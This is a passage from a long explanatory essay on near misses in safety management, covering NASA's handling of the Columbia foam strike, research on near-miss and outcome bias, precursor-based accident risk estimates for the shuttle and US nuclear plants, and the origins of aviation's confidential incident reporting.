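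By that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, managers had decided that it was no cause for concern and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the weekend anyway and correctly estimated that the debris had been travelling at about 500 miles per hour. They used a formula called Crater to predict the damage. It calculates the depth of the hole a projectile makes in a tile from the projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Boeing had tested Crater on pieces of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger, and the engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before.

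The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers did not believe it, because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of the tile. For the carbon-carbon panels, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that this would do no serious harm because foam is less dense than ice. They explained away calculations that indicated danger, whereas before Challenger, Thiokol's calculations had been reassuring and the O-rings then performed worse than predicted.

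They knew how uncertain this was, and they wanted pictures. On 21 January a contractor's manager called a shuttle manager about getting some, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his superiors in the engineering department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote. The next morning Hale asked a military representative to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers running the mission, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and she never asked the team assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

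According to notes the board obtained, Ham's reasons were that nothing could be done about any damage and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. None of the managers in charge of the flight had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do. The board later had NASA study whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew or the astronauts could have repaired the wing, and concluded that such an attempt might have got them home.

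The engineers heard that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need". They could not, because their case depended on damage that only the pictures could reveal. As on the night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

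On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. They said their analysis did not show a danger to the flight but was very uncertain. An hour later McCormack summarized this for Ham's group without the team's charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but when Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", he said yes. The official minutes of Ham's meeting did not mention the foam. Mission Control had already told the crew by email that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it.

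These managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. On 22 January Ham asked whether they could rule out dangerous damage from any piece of foam, and a senior colleague, Lambert Austin, replied "NO". Ham had also told Dittemore that the argument for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is", but she raised this mainly because the next flight would need a better argument. Vaughan recounts that even after the accident, Dittemore held up a piece of foam at a press conference, said "We were comfortable with it," and dismissed it as a likely cause.

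### How the two accidents compare

Vaughan was a researcher and writer on the Columbia board's staff, so her agreement with its report is not independent confirmation. She compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents at the three levels she had used to analyze Challenger: people's decisions, the organization's structure and outside pressure.

The decisions about foam followed much the same cycle as those about the O-rings. Each safe landing made the next foam strike look more ordinary, and flights with heavy damage came between flights with less. Earlier decisions again became evidence for later ones. Anyone who called the strike on Columbia dangerous would have had to contradict a review that many of the same managers had taken part in less than three months before.

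Organizational structure played a somewhat different role in the Columbia accident than in Challenger. Before Challenger, top managers did not hear about the launch constraint or Thiokol's objection. Everyone who needed to know about the strike on Columbia heard about it within days, but senior managers did not learn how little the engineers trusted their own analysis. Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged nobody.

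Before both accidents, the outside pressure came from budgets and promises. NASA had promised frequent flights in the 1980s and Node 2 in 2001. The shuttle programme's budget had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Vaughan writes that the board showed schedule pressure directly affecting how managers handled the strike on Columbia. The board does show that Ham worried about delaying the next flight, but it is harder to show that she would have asked for the pictures without that worry.

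Vaughan finds that one organizational cause on the board's list, an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules, did not apply to Challenger. Columbia's managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they trusted, who told them from the start that the damage would only need repair. He was an expert on tiles but not on the carbon-carbon panels. Yet the managers turned down the engineers' request partly because it had not come through the proper channel.

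Thiokol's engineers formally recommended against launching and were overruled by their managers, but the Columbia engineers never said that the shuttle was in danger. When a manager asked several of them on 27 January whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, they all said yes, although most still wanted the photographs. That makes it harder to blame the managers alone. But the Columbia engineers were asking for much less than Thiokol's had. Delaying a launch would have disrupted the schedule, whereas photographs would have taken some time from the mission's experiments while Columbia turned its wing towards the cameras.

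### Why the reforms after 1986 did not last

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters and brought astronauts into management. Engineers could now attend every level of the readiness reviews, and new databases tracked anomalies. The Rogers Commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Each space center kept its own safety staff, whose funding came from the activities they were supposed to check.

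Vaughan argues that the Commission concentrated on individual managers and poor communication and paid too little attention to the White House and Congress, which set NASA's goals and budgets. Funding rose after the accident and then fell. NASA cut its safety staff again and handed more of their work to contractors, and trend analysis got worse. Some changes had unintended side effects. Because Boeing had moved its Crater work to Houston, for instance, its most experienced analysts played no direct part in STS-107. Many people at NASA nevertheless believed that the reforms had made it a completely different agency. Vaughan also cautions, fairly, that any accidents the reforms prevented are invisible.

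After Challenger, NASA also set up a confidential channel, the NASA Safety Reporting System, so that employees and contractors could report hazards without giving their names to their managers. Such a system helps when people are afraid to report a danger they know about, or when the right person has not heard about it. Some of the Columbia engineers did keep quiet, and they told the board that they had feared ridicule. But NASA already knew about the foam from 20 years of photographs, damage counts and anomaly reports, and one more report would have gone to an organization that had already decided what foam strikes meant.

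The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. The board had expected a vigorous safety organization, and NASA officials had said in their first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem".

### An independent technical authority

To fix this, the board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with complete authority over technical questions. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Such a group could have insisted on logging the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly.

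According to Vaughan, NASA officials heard before the board's report came out that it would recommend a new safety center, and they began designing one without knowing the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center was not what the board had in mind, but NASA kept it and gave it the useful job of re-examining recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. NASA then began work on a separate technical authority. Many insiders disliked the idea because it did not match their view of who should be accountable for what, and it was hard to fit into the existing organization.

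That work was still going on when Vaughan wrote, about a year after the report. She doubted that the new center would have enough influence to overturn long-standing judgements about risk while the pressure to launch continued. She was also sceptical of NASA's effort to change its culture. NASA began by asking contractors for bids, giving them about a month over Christmas to respond. The winning firm surveyed staff, 40 percent of whom responded, and then began training managers to listen and engineers to speak up.

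## Why people judge a near miss as a success

In several experiments, some with NASA staff as participants, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University found a near-miss bias, a tendency to judge a near miss as a success and to feel safer after it. The managers who cleared the space shuttles to fly had schedules to keep and superiors to satisfy, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence came from the job and how much from ordinary human judgement. Experiments can help separate the two by giving similar evidence to people who aren't under those pressures.

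### Rating a lucky manager

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss and after a success were similar, while ratings after a failure differed significantly. The NASA participants also treated a near miss much like a success, even though NASA had lost two shuttles after long runs of near misses.

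The raters may not have been too kind to the lucky manager. If only chance separated the three missions, the decisions behind them were equally good or bad, and the manager deserved the same rating each time. By that standard, the raters' clearest mistake was letting failure change the rating. Dillon and Tinsley were more concerned about learning. A near miss can reveal a weakness that an uneventful success would not, and they argue that both the manager and the organization miss a chance to learn when nobody holds the manager accountable for it. They may be right, but managers who expect a worse rating after a near miss also have a reason not to report one.

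### Outcome bias

The ratings fit outcome bias, an older finding that people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions. The students rated the thinking behind each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

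In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. They already knew the risk, so his death gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

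Across seven matched pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of the comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their answer to the earlier version and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and avoided this problem by showing each person only one version. The gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was 0.64. The researchers were not part of the original team, and they preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses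 and analysis in advance. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore stronger than it was with only the original 20 students.

Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons for the bias. It is often sensible to judge a decision by its result, because the judge usually doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. People may keep doing this even when they do know. A bad outcome also draws attention to the arguments against a decision. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death becomes the obvious objection to operating, although it would have been just as good an objection if the patient had lived. A near miss that does no damage may not draw attention to such objections. Baron and Hershey also remark that commissions of inquiry rarely examine policies that turned out well.

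### Felt risk and calculated risk

A generous rating matters less if people remain careful in their own decisions. In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether information about near misses changed people's choices. In one experiment, participants used a computer simulation to enter daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone received data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Because they perceived less risk, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often than people without it.

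Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people who took more risk after a near miss were learning from experience. Surviving a hazard can be evidence that it is less dangerous than it seemed, and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, could then justify taking somewhat more risk. But their analysis suggests that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

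They therefore distinguish felt risk (how dangerous a situation seems) from calculated risk (the statistical probability of failure). They speculate that felt risk comes from association and calculated risk from applying rules. On this account, a person who has heard about several harmless near misses may still give the right odds, but now associates the hazard with safe outcomes. Repeating the odds may not help much, because the person already accepts them.

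*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) draws on four studies to attribute riskier choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often something generally happens and too much to the details of the case in front of them. Construal level theory, which concerns how concretely or abstractly people think about an event, predicts that concrete thinking makes this worse. If so, a vivid account of one narrow escape could lead people to overlook the failure rate that should guide their next decision. This is compatible with Dillon and Tinsley's explanation, since in both accounts people can know the correct odds and not use them.

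An organization can also fail to act on what it knows. Columbia's managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle, but they kept treating the strike as a repair job.

### What people hear about the last hurricane

Dillon and Tinsley later studied natural disasters with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. Their 2011 paper, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, compared people who had experienced a near miss with people who had not. Newswise reported that the near-miss group chose less flood insurance, and some chose none. In a second study, people who had escaped disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane. Both results held for the general public and for experts in risk analysis and natural disasters.

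Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why only some near misses reassure people, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted the reassurance.

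In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss resilient if the escape makes the system look robust, and vulnerable if it makes the system look fragile. Many events, like the queried clearance before the TWA 514 crash, fit either description. After a hurricane turns away at the last moment, a resident could hear that the town came through without damage, which leaves out the part luck played, or that only a late change of course spared it.

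In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared three groups of people facing a hypothetical hurricane. One group had no information about earlier storms, another knew of a near miss that had done no harm, and the third knew of a near miss with obvious bad consequences. People who knew of the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in the other two groups. Knowing about it raised their general optimism, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions, but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

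In an AIHA article on warnings and false alarms, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2014) concludes from the research that people told of a vulnerable near miss, one presented as almost a disaster, are about as likely to take precautions as people told of no near miss at all. If this is right, stressing how close the disaster came removes the false reassurance but adds little caution. A good account of a near miss would then be useful mainly for what it teaches about causes, such as a misleading chart or a worn part, and less for alarming people.

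These experiments also don't show that wording alone changes people's choices. Some people heard about the damage a storm nearly did, or did next door, while others heard only about the safe outcome, and Dillon herself says that such details add information. A test of wording alone would give both groups the same facts and vary only the description. The practical lesson still holds, because whoever writes up a near miss decides which facts to include.

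### When reassurance is reasonable

People are sometimes right to feel safer after a near miss. Sandman says it depends on what they already know. If they know roughly how often a dangerous act leads to a near miss and how often it leads to an accident, more near misses mean more danger. If they have little idea how often the act ends badly, each near miss without an accident is some evidence that it rarely does. He suspects that safety professionals usually think in the first way and their audiences in the second, though he says he has found no study that tests this.

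Baron and Hershey make a similar point with playing cards. Someone who doesn't know what proportion of a deck is red can learn about it by drawing cards. But if they know the deck is an ordinary one and put each card back after drawing it, another draw teaches them nothing about the proportion. How much people can learn from a near miss therefore depends on how well they understood the hazard beforehand. A crew that knows a part's failure rate from thousands of tests should learn almost nothing from one more safe trip.

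What prevented the accident also matters. Tinsley and colleagues count a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. Their results therefore do not show that people are wrong to take comfort when a safeguard works as designed. If a backup pump starts promptly when the main pump fails, and inspection later shows that the backup could have run for days, the operator has reason to trust it but still has to find out why the main pump failed. The operator would have much less reason to trust the backup if it had also come close to failing, as the secondary O-ring did on flight 51-B.

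People can easily mistake luck for such a safeguard. Sandman gives the example of nurses, who have all seen breaches of infection control that made nobody ill. He says they too often conclude that infection control is forgiving, when they should conclude that they need to be more meticulous. The first conclusion may hold for most infections but fail badly for one as unforgiving as Ebola, because it applies experience with one hazard to another.

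### Evidence from real storms

The hurricane experiments used hypothetical decisions, so participants lost nothing by declining insurance. Evidence from real storms is mixed. In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, so some South Carolinians had evacuated unnecessarily. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect. According to Dillon, they found none, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in decisions about Fran. An unnecessary evacuation is not quite the same as a near miss that people sat out at home, but it might have been expected to make them complacent.

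de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, followed people through a real near miss. In 2019 they surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas in Florida over five days while Dorian, a Category 5 hurricane, was approaching. The storm never made landfall in the state. Several months later they surveyed 255 of the same households again and found that people worried less about flooding than they had during the threat.

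This is consistent with near-miss bias but is weak evidence for it. People should worry less once a hurricane has gone, and the study did not compare them with similar people whom the storm had never threatened. People who worry less might still take as many precautions before the next storm. The first survey had a response rate of only 12 percent, and nearly half the respondents were 65 or older, about twice the share in Florida's coastal counties.

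The experimental evidence for near-miss bias also comes largely from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators. They found the effect with different people and in different settings, which strengthens the evidence, but repetition by the same team is less convincing than an independent replication like the one by Aiyer and colleagues.

Another gap is that the experiments mostly concern people deciding alone, whereas organizations decide in meetings. Dillon asks what would happen in a group where some members had experienced resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, but leaves this to future research. The Dorian study provides a hint, since people's views about flood risk were consistently related to what they thought their friends and family expected of them. In an organization, one worried engineer might alert the others or might give way to colleagues who remember only safe flights,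 and both happened at Thiokol.

### Safety climate and NASA's anomaly reports

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers, NASA Goddard's chief knowledge officer, looked for conditions under which an organization recognizes more of its near misses. For their paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, they used a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) dates the reports to 1989 to 2010, a period that includes years before and after the Columbia accident.

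The researchers tested the influence of safety climate and a project's significance. Safety climate is how much an organization's leaders emphasize safety compared with goals such as efficiency. They expected a stronger safety climate to make people look more closely at the process behind an apparently successful result. Both factors raised the rate at which people reported near misses, and together they had an effect beyond their separate effects.

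It is unclear from these records why reporting rose. NASA did not assign safety climates to its missions at random, and periods of strong leadership on safety may have differed in other ways. A more important project may also have more people to examine and document anomalies. And a near-miss report requires somebody to notice the event and be willing to write it down, and a better climate might help with either.

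Follow-up laboratory experiments addressed part of this problem by testing whether safety climate and project stakes helped people distinguish near misses from successes. Each factor helped independently. This supports the idea that climate affects what people notice, although it may also make them less afraid to report. The researchers conclude that organizations can help people recognize near misses by sending messages that emphasize a positive safety climate.

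Madsen warns that managers have to back up their messages about safety. "Employees are very good at picking up the signals that managers are giving," he told BYU News. At NASA before the Columbia accident, employees who heard a speech about safety would also have seen the countdown screensaver. Madsen attributes the underlying difficulty to a natural habit: "We tend to over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened."

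The study provides better evidence for a remedy than the hurricane experiments alone, because it includes reports people filed on the job. But it measures whether people recognize near misses, and a recognized near miss can still go uncorrected, as the foam loss on STS-112 did. In a later article, Tinsley blames organizations' failure to learn from near misses partly on basic psychology and sometimes on dysfunctional leadership.

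## What near misses reveal about the chance of an accident

In some experiments on near-miss bias, researchers gave participants figures on past failures. An organization managing a real hazard has to estimate the chance of an accident itself, often before it has had one. Near misses help because there are enough of them to count, but the count is of little use without some idea of how likely each kind of near miss was to end in an accident.

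### How often, and how likely to end badly

For rare events, the accident rate is roughly a sum over types of precursor:

A ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here A is the expected number of accidents per flight, and n is the number of precursor types. For each type i, fᵢ is how often it occurs per flight, and pᵢ is the chance that one occurrence becomes an accident. The formula assumes that every accident begins with a precursor on the list and that no event counts under two types. It is approximate because two precursors can occur on the same flight, which can have only one accident. The error is small when the products fᵢpᵢ are small.

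O-ring damage and foam loss were two precursors on the space shuttle. Before the Challenger accident, O-rings in the boosters' field joints came back damaged from 7 of the 23 flights with data, so f₁ is about 0.30. (The count of 14 flights in 24 includes the nozzle joints.) The left bipod ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten, so f₂ is about 0.10. Nobody knew p₁ or p₂. If both were 1 in 100, which is purely an assumption, these two precursors would together destroy a shuttle about once in 250 flights. If p₁ were 1 in 10 instead, they would do so about once in 32 flights.

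Histories of accidents are a poor guide to p. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) list past accidents alongside the warnings and knowledge that people did not use. They cite a wide range of studies suggesting that many accidents were avoidable, and remark that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun". This evidence concerns how often accidents are preceded by warnings. To estimate how often warnings are followed by accidents, which the formula requires, somebody must also count the warnings that came to nothing.

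### What 24 safe flights could teach

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. An observer who knows nothing about rockets might start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of s successes in a row is (1 − q)ˢ. Averaging all possible values of q, each weighted by that chance, gives a chance of 1/(s + 2) that the next flight fails.

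After one safe flight the estimate is 1 in 3, and after 24 it is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent. Every return lowers it, whether the O-rings come back clean or burned. Even so, this naive method does not support the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's management claimed, which would require 99,998 flights without a loss.

An observer who counts damaged field joints gets a different history. The table compares the two approaches at three dates. The rows that use damage cover only losses through the field joint, and both fixed values of p are assumptions.

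| Basis of the estimate | After 9 flights (end of 1983) | After 12 flights (September 1984) | After 24 flights (January 1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe returns only | 9.1% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Flights with field-joint damage | 1 of 8 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 23 |
| Damage, assuming p = 1 in 10 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Damage, assuming p = 1 in 100 | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.30% |

Three flights in 1984 all returned safely but with damaged field joints. The estimated risk fell by about a fifth when based on returns but nearly tripled when based on damage, for any assumed value of p. The damage-based estimate then dipped because only 3 of the next 12 flights had damage, not simply because they returned safely.

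The two assumed values of p still give answers that differ by a factor of ten, and flight experience alone could not settle which was better. If an observer knows nothing else about p and applies the same uniform prior to it, the seven damaged flights, all of which returned, give an estimate of 1 in 9. Multiplying by 7/23 gives 3.4 percent, almost the same as the estimate from counting returns. Each further damaged flight that landed safely would lower the estimate of p again. Counting near misses therefore protects against false reassurance only if the estimate of p uses evidence other than safe returns, such as bench tests or an understanding of how the joint works.

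NASA did have such evidence, including Thiokol's bench tests of cold O-rings. Feynman also gave a reason to doubt that p was constant. Erosion meant the equipment was not working as expected, and he warned that it could deviate even further in a way nobody understood.

### The flights missing from the temperature comparison

Both f and p can depend on conditions such as temperature. In the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch, participants looked only at the seven flights with field-joint damage. The coldest, at 53°F, had the most damage, but the warmest, at 75°F, had the second most. Damage plotted against temperature made a U shape, and people concluded there was no evidence of a temperature effect.

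They had left out the 16 undamaged flights because they thought these carried no information. All 16 had launched at 66°F or warmer. Of all 23 flights, the four below 65°F all had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, Cherry asks what would have happened if the 75°F flight had come back with one damaged O-ring instead of two. The U-shaped plot of O-ring damage against temperature would have lost its right-hand side, and people might have reached the correct conclusion even from incomplete data. So one extra sooty ring on a warm day may have done a lot to hide the effect of cold.

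Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate what cold did to the risk. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating the chance of a yes-or-no event to some measured quantity. In its simplest form here, with d as the chance of damage and t as the temperature, the model is

log(d / (1 − d)) = a + bt

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and the logarithm keeps d between 0 and 1. They fitted one version to the number of damaged rings among the six in the field joints and another to whether a flight had any damage at all. Both showed strong evidence of a temperature effect.

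A damaged ring does not always cause a joint to fail, so they also needed a risk assessment to estimate the chance of failure. At 31°F, the forecast they used for the launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced this to about 2 percent, which is still very high for a crewed launch and 2,000 times management's figure for losing a shuttle from any cause.

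The model's estimate at 31°F is an extrapolation. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, so the flight record could not confirm the shape of the curve over the next 22 degrees. A different formula could fit the 23 flights about as well and give a very different answer at 31°F. The analysis also came after the accident, when everyone knew that temperature was the variable to look at. The 13 percent is best taken as a rough figure. The 60°F estimate is more reliable because it falls within the range of earlier flights, although its step from damage to disaster is still uncertain.

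But NASA did not need a reliable figure for 31°F to make a better decision. All four flights in cool weather had been damaged, which was a reason to wait for a warm day, and the lack of any experience at 31°F was another.

NASA had little interest in this kind of work before the Challenger accident. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything", and argues that resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. Attitudes changed somewhat afterwards. A National Academies committee did a trend and risk analysis of the old O-rings to show NASA what was possible. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles that began in 1988 because astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about them.

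### What repeated success teaches

The 1 in 26 estimate assumes that the shuttle's chance of failure is fixed but unknown, so each flight provides evidence about it, like a draw from Baron and Hershey's unfamiliar deck of cards. On a rival view, the chance of failure rises after a success because people respond by changing the system.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, describe how a system can become more likely to fail while people take its successes as evidence of safety. They call the process fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. As successes accumulate, people get used to the hazard and think future success is more likely. They keep adjusting the system, and the adjustments reduce its actual chance of success until a serious failure occurs.

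A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a vehicle starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and after each safe flight its operator reduces the safety margins enough to raise that chance by a fifth. By the 25th flight, the chance of failure is 8 percent. The operator still has about a two in three chance of completing the first 24 flights without an accident. If it does, a risk estimate based only on the number of safe flights will have fallen steadily to 3.8 percent.

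A system can also become more dangerous through changes meant to make it safer, as the shuttle did when NASA raised the pressure of its leak check. Counting damaged nozzle rings revealed the extra damage, which counting safe returns could not. Fine-tuning is harder to detect when it affects p, for instance when an organization accepts thinner safety margins while the visible damage stays the same. Near misses then remain as frequent as before, but each one is more dangerous.

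After a success, an organization can hold its margins fixed instead of fine-tuning, and use the extra flights to learn about its hardware. Each safe flight is then a reason for some confidence. Which of these happens depends on whether anyone measures the margin itself, such as how much of an O-ring's thickness is left after a flight, instead of the outcome.

### Precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated p for individual near misses for decades. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review group recommended in 1978 that analysts study precursors with the methods of a major reactor risk study. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A special inquiry called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry, and the Commission responded by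 setting up its precursor programme.

Plant operators have to report certain events to the Commission. A contractor screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and drops about 85 percent. For each of the rest, an analyst either shows by a simple argument that the risk was small or uses a computer model of that plant. The model includes the chances that the plant's pumps, valves, power supplies and operators will fail, and the analyst alters it to match the event. The analyst marks equipment that broke as failed but leaves equipment that worked with its ordinary chance of failing, because it may have worked that day by luck.

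When something upsets a plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that such an event would go on to damage the reactor core. Suppose a hypothetical plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the other runs perfectly. If the second generator fails 1 time in 50, and operators fail to restore power in time in 1 such case in 20, the conditional probability is 1 in 1,000, even though the second generator worked this time.

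Sometimes equipment is out of order but nothing happens that would require it. In those cases the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event of either kind counts as a precursor at 1 in a million and as a "significant precursor" at 1 in 1,000, when the Commission reports it to Congress. (For upsets, the lower threshold is higher at some plants, to keep out routine shutdowns.)

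One of the significant precursors occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. A false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the water level in a steam generator dropped. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the loss of cooling water caused a partial meltdown.

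The Commission's analysts put the conditional probability for Davis-Besse at 1 in 1,000, so the event barely qualified as significant. They scored it retrospectively because the programme did not exist in 1977. Of the 24 significant precursors listed from January 1974 to January 1979, 19 have higher scores, so a regulator who worked down such a list from the top would have reached Davis-Besse late. But the event was valuable mainly because it showed how an accident could happen, and its low score did not make that less useful to another plant with the same valve.

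The list also allows a rough check of the formula. The 24 probabilities add up to about 0.9, so the expected number of core-damage accidents from events like these was roughly one, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. This is encouraging, but a single accident is compatible with a wide range of expected totals, and the analysts knew about Three Mile Island when they scored the events. Two events make up most of the sum. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled safety systems (0.4). In 1978 failed instruments at Rancho Seco led to a steam generator boiling dry (0.3).

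As of July 2024, no precursor since 2002 had reached the 1 in 1,000 level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years in the programme's history. The Commission concludes that the industry's risk management is working, because no group of precursors is becoming significantly more common. With about seven precursors a year, though, such a test would detect only a fairly large change. The report notes that failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, tying the record, although the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

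### Unknown paths and changed systems

The formula covers only the paths that somebody has put on the list. A more honest version would add a term u, for accidents that begin in ways nobody has identified:

A ≈ f₁p₁ + … + fₙpₙ + u

We learn very little about u by counting known precursors, and the count can even make the total look more complete than it is. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett address this in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* by working out how much margin to leave between a calculated risk and the limit it has to meet.

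The calculation can also leave out well-known paths to an accident. The fire at Browns Ferry has the highest score of any event on the Commission's list from 1974 onwards, yet as of 2024 most of the Commission's plant models did not include fires inside the plant. Analysts judge fire risk separately, partly from the plant owners' studies. Not all the models included earthquakes until December 2017. Some failures never reach the analysts, because operators do not usually have to report the loss of one backup when others remain.

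Estimates of f and p also become less reliable as the system changes, because they describe the equipment, people and conditions that produced the data. For example, NASA's experience at 53°F was a weak guide to what would happen at 31°F, and a new AI model may have little in common with the one whose failures its developer has counted. Some knowledge usually carries over, particularly about parts that have not changed, but anyone who reuses an old number has to justify it.

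The best-known shortcut avoids estimating p. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies have taken this to mean that reducing small accidents will reduce large ones in proportion. Critics object that nobody can now check the case files behind the ratio, and that the causes of minor injuries often differ from those of disasters.

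In the formula, a fixed ratio means p is the same for every type of event, which is plainly false at nuclear plants. Among the Commission's precursors, p ranges from 1 in a million to 4 in 10. From 2015 to 2024, two precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, and the other 72 made up the rest. If the industry had prevented half of those 72 but neither loss of power, it would have cut the number of precursors by almost half and the risk by perhaps a sixth.

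Heinrich's own claim was narrower and more defensible than the popular version because it concerned accidents of the same kind. Within one type of event, such as a relief valve sticking open, fewer occurrences should mean fewer accidents as long as p, the probability that an occurrence leads to an accident, stays the same. But preventing cuts and falls at a refinery does nothing to control the pressure in its tanks.

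## How confidential incident reporting works in aviation

Many near misses in aviation begin with a misheard clearance or a misread chart, which may leave no trace except in the memory of the person who made the mistake. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) encourages that person to report it. NASA runs the system, and the FAA provides most of the money. Reports are confidential, meaning that NASA knows who sent each one but removes the sender's identity before anyone else sees it.

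### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. It launched a programme on 30 April 1975, five months after the crash of TWA 514, but had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told General Aviation News (2012) that the programme failed because pilots weren't going to admit their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA.

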